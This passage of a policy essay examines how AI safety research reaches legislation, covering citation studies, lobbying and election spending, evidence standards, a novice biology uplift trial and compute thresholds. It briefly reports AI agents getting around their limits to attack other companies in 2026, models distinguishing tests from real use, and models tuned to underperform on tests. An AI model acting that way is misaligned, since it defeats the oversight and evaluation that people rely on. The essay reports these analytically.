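Many citations of research in policy documents are passing mentions. For *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) looked for policy documents built around a single paper, to train a model to write policy briefs. They started with 140,000 pairs of a paper and a policy document that cited it and at most two other papers. A language model then checked whether each document centred on the paper, and only 639 pairs passed, fewer than one in 200. The filter was strict because the team needed good training examples, so the true share of influential citations is probably higher.

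Research can also influence a law without being cited. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic had done two years earlier, but legislators don't have to credit anyone in a statute. Officials also often learn about research second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) found that governments cited think tanks more than any other source of science-based policy information in 13 of 17 issue areas, though in only 8 of 22 fields of research. An official who learns of a safety paper through a think tank's report will probably cite the think tank.

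### Researchers and officials as two communities

In 1979 the psychologist Nathan Caplan argued that researchers and policymakers belong to two communities with different values, languages and rewards. He had helped to interview 204 senior federal officials about their use of social science, and scholars still use his explanation for the gap between research and policy. Researchers advance by publishing new results with careful qualifications, while officials need a usable answer by a certain date and have to defend it to people who have not read the research.

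AI researchers who want to write a policy brief about their work have few places to publish it and little to gain professionally. Wu and colleagues found 85 published cases in which scientists wrote a policy brief about their own paper. The journals they name cover energy, climate, cities, sustainability and health, but not computing.

Lawmakers have asked for things that researchers could not supply. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI rules in the EU, the United States and China with the technical methods available at the time. The EU's AI Act required developers of the most capable models to test them for serious risks, but many of these risks had no test. Both the EU and the United States wanted developers to report very large training runs, but governments had no way to verify whether one was taking place.

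Caplan's account leaves out AI companies, which employ many safety researchers, hold much of the evidence and lobby the officials who would use it. Researchers and policymakers also overlap more in AI safety than he suggests, since people move between research groups, developers and the agencies that oversee them. Better communication, which researchers have tested in experiments, can help officials who have not understood a finding, but it will do less when officials understand the finding and don't want to upset a large employer.

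### Direct, gradual and tactical uses

Carol Weiss, a sociologist writing at the same time as Caplan, thought people were looking for the wrong kind of influence. She listed seven meanings of "using" research, which later scholars usually reduce to three.

| Use | What happens | A possible case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A finding helps an official make a particular decision | Officials judged GPT-5.6 as capable as the models they had already restricted, and OpenAI delayed its full release |
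| Gradual | Research changes how people see a problem, often over years | Safety frameworks moved from company policy into state law |
| Tactical | Officials use research to support a position they already hold, or as a reason to wait | A government answers demands for a law by commissioning a study |

Most people who ask whether research reaches law are thinking of direct use, but Weiss thought this was uncommon. Gradual use has the best record in AI safety, but it is also the hardest to measure, because few people remember where they first came across an idea by the time it becomes law.

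Tactical use of research can look like direct use at first. If officials base rules on the report that the federal AI task force has commissioned, they will be using it directly. Their use will be tactical if they cite the report as a reason to wait whenever someone proposes a rule, although people disagree about how much evidence a government should wait for. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, draw on Weiss to make a similar point about their data, which show that a committee cited a paper but not why.

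### Brief openings

The political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up a subject at one time and not another. From 247 interviews about American health and transport policy in the late 1970s, he concluded that public concern about a problem, specialists' proposals and political will develop largely independently of one another. Major change becomes possible when the three coincide. These openings are short, so a proposal has a much better chance if it is ready beforehand.

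California's two attempts at an AI safety law suggest that a proposal also has to suit the politics of the moment, however good the research behind it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's first bill in September 2024 and signed his second, SB 53, a year later. Both bills addressed the same problem, but SB 53 required much less of companies and faced less opposition.

Kingdon's account fits almost any law after it passes, as a meeting of problem, proposal and political will, but it does not predict when the next opening will come. Its advice to prepare proposals early is more useful than its explanation of why laws pass.

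### Why safety institutes and summits came quickly

Governments were very quick to take up one proposal from AI safety, the creation of national AI safety institutes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In April the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same week. By comparison, the EU's AI Act took three years to go from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to final approval in May 2024.

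All of Kingdon's conditions were met. ChatGPT had made the problem visible, researchers already wanted governments to be able to test models, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted his country to lead on the subject. The institutes were also easy to create because ministers could set them up without a vote on a new law, and the industry had little reason to object since they placed no legal duties on companies. The institutes could hire researchers directly, which brought Caplan's two communities, researchers and policymakers, into closer contact.

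Governments set up the institutes without passing statutes. This was quicker, but it left the institutes with no legal power at first to demand access to a model or delay its release, and it made them easier for a new government to change. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and later that year his administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name.

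### Technical staff and the legislative calendar

Until 1995, Congress funded the Office of Technology Assessment, which employed about 140 people to write reports for its committees. A team in the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit body, now does some of this work. Furnas and colleagues note that Congress has to deal with more issues, more quickly, with less in-house expertise, and they see this as one reason committees rely more on outside science. The share of American policy documents that cite research rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to more than 35 per cent in 2020. That is far above the 7.7 per cent in Murat and colleagues' count, which covers official documents of every kind from around the world.

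Agencies are short of specialists. The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024, but that number included lawyers, economists and administrators. According to Stanford's AI Index, fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went to work for a government in the early 2020s. Reuel and colleagues argue that governments need technical experts at every stage, from choosing priorities to enforcing rules. Without such staff, a committee has little basis for choosing between two experts who disagree.

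Legislative calendars make it harder for research to reach law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will expire and have to be reintroduced. California's legislature held its hearing on the Hugging Face attack on 10 August 2026, three weeks before the last day to pass bills that session. The next session was due to open on 7 December.

Research reaches policy documents slowly. Fang and colleagues found that policy documents had cited 6.5 per cent of papers published in 2010, but only 0.8 per cent of those published in 2019. In Furnas and colleagues' data, papers that only one party's committees had cited were about eight years old on average. An AI paper that old today dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so a legislature that waited as long for research on AI agents would be regulating obsolete systems.

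### Lobbying

Lobbyists can supply information when legislators need it. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. That was a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and more than six for each member of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year.

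The largest technology companies still spend the most on lobbying. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* reports that eight of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Frontier developers spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing faster. In 2025 OpenAI spent nearly $3 million and Anthropic $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1 million and Anthropic $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports a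 combined $3.17 million in the second. The two companies therefore spent nearly as much in six months as in all of 2025. In the third quarter they and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO.

These sums are tiny for the companies. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would earn its 2025 lobbying budget in about 24 minutes. Few academic research groups could afford even a quarter of that budget.

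### Election money

AI companies and their backers have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million before the November midterms to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors.

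AI money in the elections went to two opposing networks. One advocate of regulation told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is not true of the elections. The details below come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
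| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25m each), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's Dario Amodei ($1m), with millions from Anthropic to a linked nonprofit on condition that it not spend them on elections |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1m against him | About $15m for him |

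Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress, although his side spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) similarly found that most of the two industries' combined spending in competitive races went to losing candidates.

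The money has not clearly bought victory for either side, but it may still discourage legislators. White attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage to lawmakers' fear of them. A state legislator who saw what opponents spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and a count of bills would miss that decision. There is better evidence that ordinary bargaining weakens laws, as it did with SB 53 before either network had spent much.

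### Party differences in the use of science

Furnas and colleagues examined 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 think tank publications to compare how the two main American parties use research. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

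The parties also cite different papers. Of the papers with at least two citations from congressional committees, 31.1 per cent had been cited by both parties, compared with the 58.7 per cent expected if party made no difference. The gap persisted among documents on the same subject. A left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each published a paper on the minimum wage, and only one of the 62 studies they cited between them appeared in both.

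Trust may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,500 officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96 per cent of Democrats but only 63.7 per cent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Scientists, who are mostly Democrats, may also study questions that interest Democrats more. However, citing less science does not necessarily mean using less evidence.

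None of this research was about AI, and it is unclear whether AI will follow the pattern. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so opposition to federal pre-emption crossed party lines. But the three states with frontier safety laws all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed them. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas said that "the more political a topic, the more partisan the science seems to be". He said tax policy was an exception because both parties want to get it right and cite some of the same economists. AI safety researchers would find it easier to influence law if both parties treated their subject more like tax policy than climate change.

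When the Democrats take over Congress in January, its committees will probably cite more science, though that does not guarantee more laws. In the past, a committee that switched from Republican to Democratic control cited science an average of 196 more times over the next two years.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 did more than the papers

Researchers had warned for years that AI agents might get around the limits placed on them, but officials responded much faster once agents had done it to real companies. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Within three weeks California's legislature held a hearing, and within ten weeks six companies signed the White House Accord. Probably few papers, if any, have led to as much action so quickly.

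But the incidents do not explain all of that year's changes. The executive order that gave the government early access to leading models came in June, before OpenAI's disclosure. The midterms were also approaching, and many voters were angry about AI for other reasons. Sledge attributes the super PACs' retreat to anger over data centres and jobs, and on election night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A politician responding to that anger might limit construction without changing how models are tested.

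Research also shaped the response to the attack. The Accord calls for outside auditors, and the task force wants a system for reporting incidents. Researchers had published proposals for both before the attack, although it is unclear whether the Accord's drafters used them. METR's investigation gave officials a more detailed account of the attack than a news report could have.

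## How much evidence should there be before governments act?

Officials can nearly always respond to a proposed AI rule by saying that the evidence is incomplete. They may be sincere, since a rule based on a guess can do harm, or they may be avoiding a decision. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's first AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Nearly everyone supports evidence-based policy in that sense, but people disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is weak and who should have to supply more of it.

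### Two views of weak evidence

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, helped write the main academic case for evidence-based AI policy. A 2024 version held that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. In a fuller 2025 version, twenty authors, including Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, asked officials to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They also noted that fields differ over what counts as evidence. Health officials look for randomised trials, while economic policymakers also rely on theory and forecasts. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a catastrophe, so the medical standard would be hard to apply to the worst AI risks.

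In the meantime, Bommasani's group asked governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. It also suggested agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which response, so that people who disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear can still work together.

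Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to the 2024 version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to study, because the available evidence is already skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers can also measure a model's score on a standard test far more easily than its effect on a society. And a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

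Casper and colleagues draw their most pointed argument from history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco unless "supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print both quotations beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing the California bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay as its head of research and later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

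The comparison shows that an industry with something to hide will ask for more evidence, but not that everyone who asks is hiding something. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were denying evidence that existed, whereas much of the evidence on the most severe AI risks does not exist yet. The parallel is closer where AI companies withhold what they know about their models. Bommasani's group also cited tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of abuses to avoid.

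Casper and colleagues also complained that the 2024 article did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. The 2025 version lists such ties.

### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help produce the missing information.

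A government could require companies to register any model trained with more than a set number of operations, known as a compute threshold. Computation is a poor guide to danger, which would matter a lot if the government banned models above the threshold. If it only requires registration, the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

They list fifteen goals of this kind and compare seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The table leaves out measures that were still proposals.

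| Goal | Adopted in full | Adopted in part |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute to study AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | |
| Basic facts and intended uses | EU | China, South Korea |
| Internal risk assessments | EU, South Korea | China |
| Independent risk assessments | | China, EU, South Korea |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | China, South Korea |
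| Monitoring reports after release | EU | |
| Account of security measures | EU | China |
| Account of computing resources | | EU |
| Account of shutdown procedures | | EU |
| Documents open to authorities and, redacted, to the public | | China, EU, South Korea |
| Courts able to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | | |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Whistleblower protection | China, EU | |
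| Incident reporting | EU | |

The EU had adopted nine goals in full and five in part. China had adopted three in full and six in part, and South Korea three and five. Canada, the UK and the US each had only an institute, and Brazil had only a bill that had not yet become law. The comparison counts legal texts, so a high score does not mean that useful evidence is arriving. It also predates the American state laws. A badly drafted process rule can miss what it was meant to catch. For example, SB 53, one of those state laws, did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

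Letting courts compare developers' risk assessments, the goal that no jurisdiction had adopted, is meant to make those assessments honest. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may find what they wrote. If every developer has to write a risk assessment and a court can compare it with competitors' assessments, companies can no longer protect themselves by staying silent. A company could still write vaguely, but its vagueness would at least be visible next to a rival's detail.

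Some critics complain that this paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of it. Other critics fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information produced under those rules persuaded legislators, and that evidence-based policy should work this way. Their reply is mostly convincing, though legislators can also overreact to one alarming report.

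Rules that produce evidence now have broad support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, recommends that policymakers seek better reporting by frontier developers. The current disagreement is over substantive rules.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

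In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the dilemma arises because scientists cannot yet reliably predict or explain what models do, and because companies keep much of what they know private. More research would ease the dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues also identify two obstacles that better evidence would not remove: companies do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause, and governments are slow and short of expertise.

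The new edition also gives more weight to an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. In one study it cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, even though their scores on standard tests barely changed. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so more of the usual testing may be less useful than officials hope.

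Bengio and colleagues find that China, the EU and the United States have begun to require or encourage safety tests, disclosures and incident reports that will supply evidence. Their account makes no policy recommendations and covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the break-ins of 2026.

### The novice biology trial

Research on biological weapons shows how slowly good evidence can arrive. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. Those scores did not establish whether the model could help a beginner do laboratory work.

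*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of that question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The trial directly measures marginal risk, so it is the kind of study Bommasani's group wants.

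Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, against 55.3 per cent without it), and they tended to get further through each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one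 is still possible.

The setting was also artificial. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks, which made the work easier than a real project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined person would practise more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

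Companies released newer models while the trial was running. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the last session. The results came out on 18 February 2026, six months after that session. By then, Anthropic had gone from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. By December 2026, the newest model in the trial was more than fifteen months old. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can now do some biological design work on their own and let experts try far more designs than before. The trial did not test agents of this kind, and its participants were not experts.

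Reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones. If a model from 2025 had clearly helped beginners, a stronger model would very probably help them too, unless its developer had added safeguards. A finding that the 2025 model did not help much is weak evidence about its successors.

The kind of task matters as well as the date. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. Two officials who had each read only one of these two papers could reach nearly opposite views.

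The laboratory trial still changed minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell within a noticeably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's predictions. Some of this narrowing may have come from people moving towards the group's view. The same forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, which gives officials some idea of how useful it would be to repeat the trial.

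### When a study is worth the wait

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a government needs. Suppose a harm has probability *p* and would cost society 100, and a rule that costs 2 would halve that probability. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 100*p*, and acting has an expected cost of 2 + 50*p*. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost if *p* is above 4 per cent, so a government can be right to act even if it thinks the harm will probably never happen.

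Suppose officials think the risk over the next ten years is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. The average is 5.5 per cent, so acting now is better than never acting. But officials could learn from a study in a year which figure is right, and if the risk turned out to be low, they would save the cost of the rule. Waiting for the result would mean a year without protection.

| Choice | Expected cost if the risk is 10% | Expected cost if the risk is 1% | Average |
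|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Act now | 7 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Wait for the study, with a tenth of the risk in the first year | 7.5 | 1 | 4.25 |
| Wait for the study, with half of the risk in the first year | 9.5 | 1 | 5.25 |

Waiting is better as long as less than 30 per cent of the danger falls in the first year. This is true if the danger is spread evenly over the decade, which puts only 10 per cent in the first year, but not if it may arrive with the next two or three models.

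This assumes a perfect study. Suppose the study has a 36 per cent chance of detecting the high risk when it is real, the figure from the novice trial, and produces no false positives. If it finds nothing, officials should lower their estimate from 5.5 to about 4.5 per cent. That is still above the 4 per cent threshold, so they should act whatever the study finds and have no reason to wait for it. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, a negative result would lower the estimate to 1.8 per cent and change the decision. A legislature could fairly ask which result would change its vote before it postpones a rule to wait for a study.

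The case for waiting is also weaker if the rule is easy to repeal. If the cost of 2 and the danger are both spread evenly over the ten years, adopting the rule now and dropping it after a year if the study is reassuring has an average cost of 4.08, against 4.15 for waiting for the study first. This small advantage depends on legislators actually dropping the rule, and people who worry about entrenchment doubt that they would.

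The size of the harm matters most. If it is 1,000 instead of 100, acting is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.4 per cent, so officials who disagree about whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent should still agree to act. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the harm in advance. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same done for the most severe AI risks.

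In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to this whole way of thinking. They call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI meaningless because there is no past data to check them against. The numbers above are invented, but a government that decides to wait is also relying on a guess about how large and how near the danger is. Writing the numbers down lets other people see that guess.

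### Resilience, preparation and prohibition

One way around the problem is to choose measures that do not depend much on the estimate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a speed that people and organisations set. They want governments to reform institutions and to centre their defences on resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand damage and recover from it. They call resilience "the most neglected component today".

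They criticise people who see slowing AI as the main way to stay safe, and also people who defend existing professions and procedures for their own sake. In their example from medicine, clinical trials become the obstacle if AI speeds up drug discovery. They would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient, while others would only point out the delay.

Governments need less evidence to justify building resilience than to justify a ban, because a hospital that can keep running when its software fails is better off whether the chance of an AI-assisted attack is 1 or 10 per cent. Resilience helps less against a disaster that leaves no survivors. It also takes time to build, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone is guarding against the risks.

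In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the expertise and powers they would need later. They argue that this takes years, so a government that starts only when dangerous systems exist will be too late. The think tank IFP reaches a similar view in assessing the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but much weaker evidence about the consequences, and still supports some preparation.

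Supporters of precaution would put the burden of proof on developers. In the version that Bullock (2026) describes and rejects, governments would restrict frontier models until developers adequately showed that the models were safe. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and prohibit the most advanced systems. Nair (2026), in *US AI Policy Whiplash*, notes that the bill came within 48 hours of the US government endorsing non-binding international principles that leave oversight to each sector.

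The best argument for precaution is that societies usually learn to regulate from accidents, and nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. The main difficulty is the standard of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give firm, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, so a duty to prove safety might amount to a ban in practice. Many supporters of such a duty would accept a ban, and say that a system nobody can show to be safe should not exist yet.

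### Disagreements about facts and about error

Some of this dispute is about factual questions, and evidence could change people's opinions on all of them. Kapoor and colleagues think that slow-moving organisations will limit how fast AI changes society, while supporters of a ban expect the worst harm to arrive before institutions can adapt. The break-ins of 2026 offer some support for both views. Agents were able to attack other companies before organisations had restructured to use them, but the damage was limited and the victims recovered. People also disagree about whether smaller accidents would give warning of a large one, and whether legislatures repeal rules that turn out to be useless.

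Even with more evidence, governments would still have to decide who should carry the risk of a mistake. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes this as a choice of legal default, between letting developers proceed until someone shows harm and stopping them until they show safety. An unnecessary rule costs developers money, but it also makes patients wait longer for new drugs. If governments fail to act when they should, the harm falls largely on people who never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the product.

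Suppose two legislators both accept that the harm in the example is 3 per cent likely. One counts losses to bystanders the same as any other loss, so the threshold for acting stays at 4 per cent and this legislator decides to wait. The other counts them double, which lowers the threshold to 2 per cent, and votes for the rule.

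## What happens to a research result after it becomes law?

A rule reflects what researchers knew when legislators wrote it. If the finding behind it later becomes less accurate, the text stays the same until someone amends it. The compute threshold in AI law is a well-documented example. It rests on a finding that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, predicts how capable the model will be.

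### From a scaling law to a legal threshold

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, based mostly on work at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of text, a quantity called loss. When they divided compute well between a larger model and more data, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. The pattern was steady enough for a developer to forecast a model's loss before training it. Kaplan and McCandlish later helped found Anthropic.

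Legislators could use this result because compute is easy to estimate. Developers split their training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

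Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, is roughly this size. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, the example model would need about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 19 weeks on 10,000 chips. Training would actually take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

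Four sets of rules have used such a threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer must do above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Tell the government about training plans, report how it protects the weights, share safety test results | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
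| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Report on each release and on critical incidents, with further duties for large companies | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Broadly similar duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The example model is above the European threshold but below the American one, so the EU would regulate it as a possible danger to society, while California would not require a report on its release.

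The rules also differ in what they count. The EU's Act suggests including fine-tuning and other work done after the main training run, as well as generating artificial training data. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run, called pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers now use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

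### Why researchers chose compute

Heim and Koessler, then at GovAI, argued that compute was the best available measure for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate it before training starts, in time to put security in place. A cloud company can confirm it from chip use without learning how the model works. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because the cost of computing rises in proportion to the amount used. At 2024 rental prices, they estimated that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

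They also considered compute hard to manipulate. A company can tune a model to do worse on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imperfect and the errors accumulate. They therefore wanted a compute threshold to trigger only oversight and testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards a company must adopt.

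In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether compute tracks risk well enough to regulate by, and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism overlooked the purpose of a threshold, which is a first filter and does not have to measure risk accurately. Their reply works for harmless models above the threshold, because later tests can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, because nobody is required to test those. An obsolete threshold leaves dangerous models untested in this way.

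*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examined ways to get a capable model with less training compute, such as building on an existing model or letting a model work longer on each answer. It recommended closing these loopholes and keeping compute thresholds, because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems early.

### The effect of better algorithms

Even a company that isn't looking for loopholes needs less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability level that took 10^26 operations to reach would take 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. A model trained with that much compute would fall below both the European and American thresholds.

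Such estimates are uncertain, so the table below also shows a slower and a faster rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

The calculation probably overstates the fall, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In a hypothetical example, a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 operations only 10% more efficient. A gain measured on the largest models would therefore be somewhat smaller for a developer trying to match them with a thirty-sixth of the compute.

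Heim and Koessler had anticipated the problem but expected any shift to be gradual. Training runs were also growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold would have covered more models over time if that growth had continued everywhere.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

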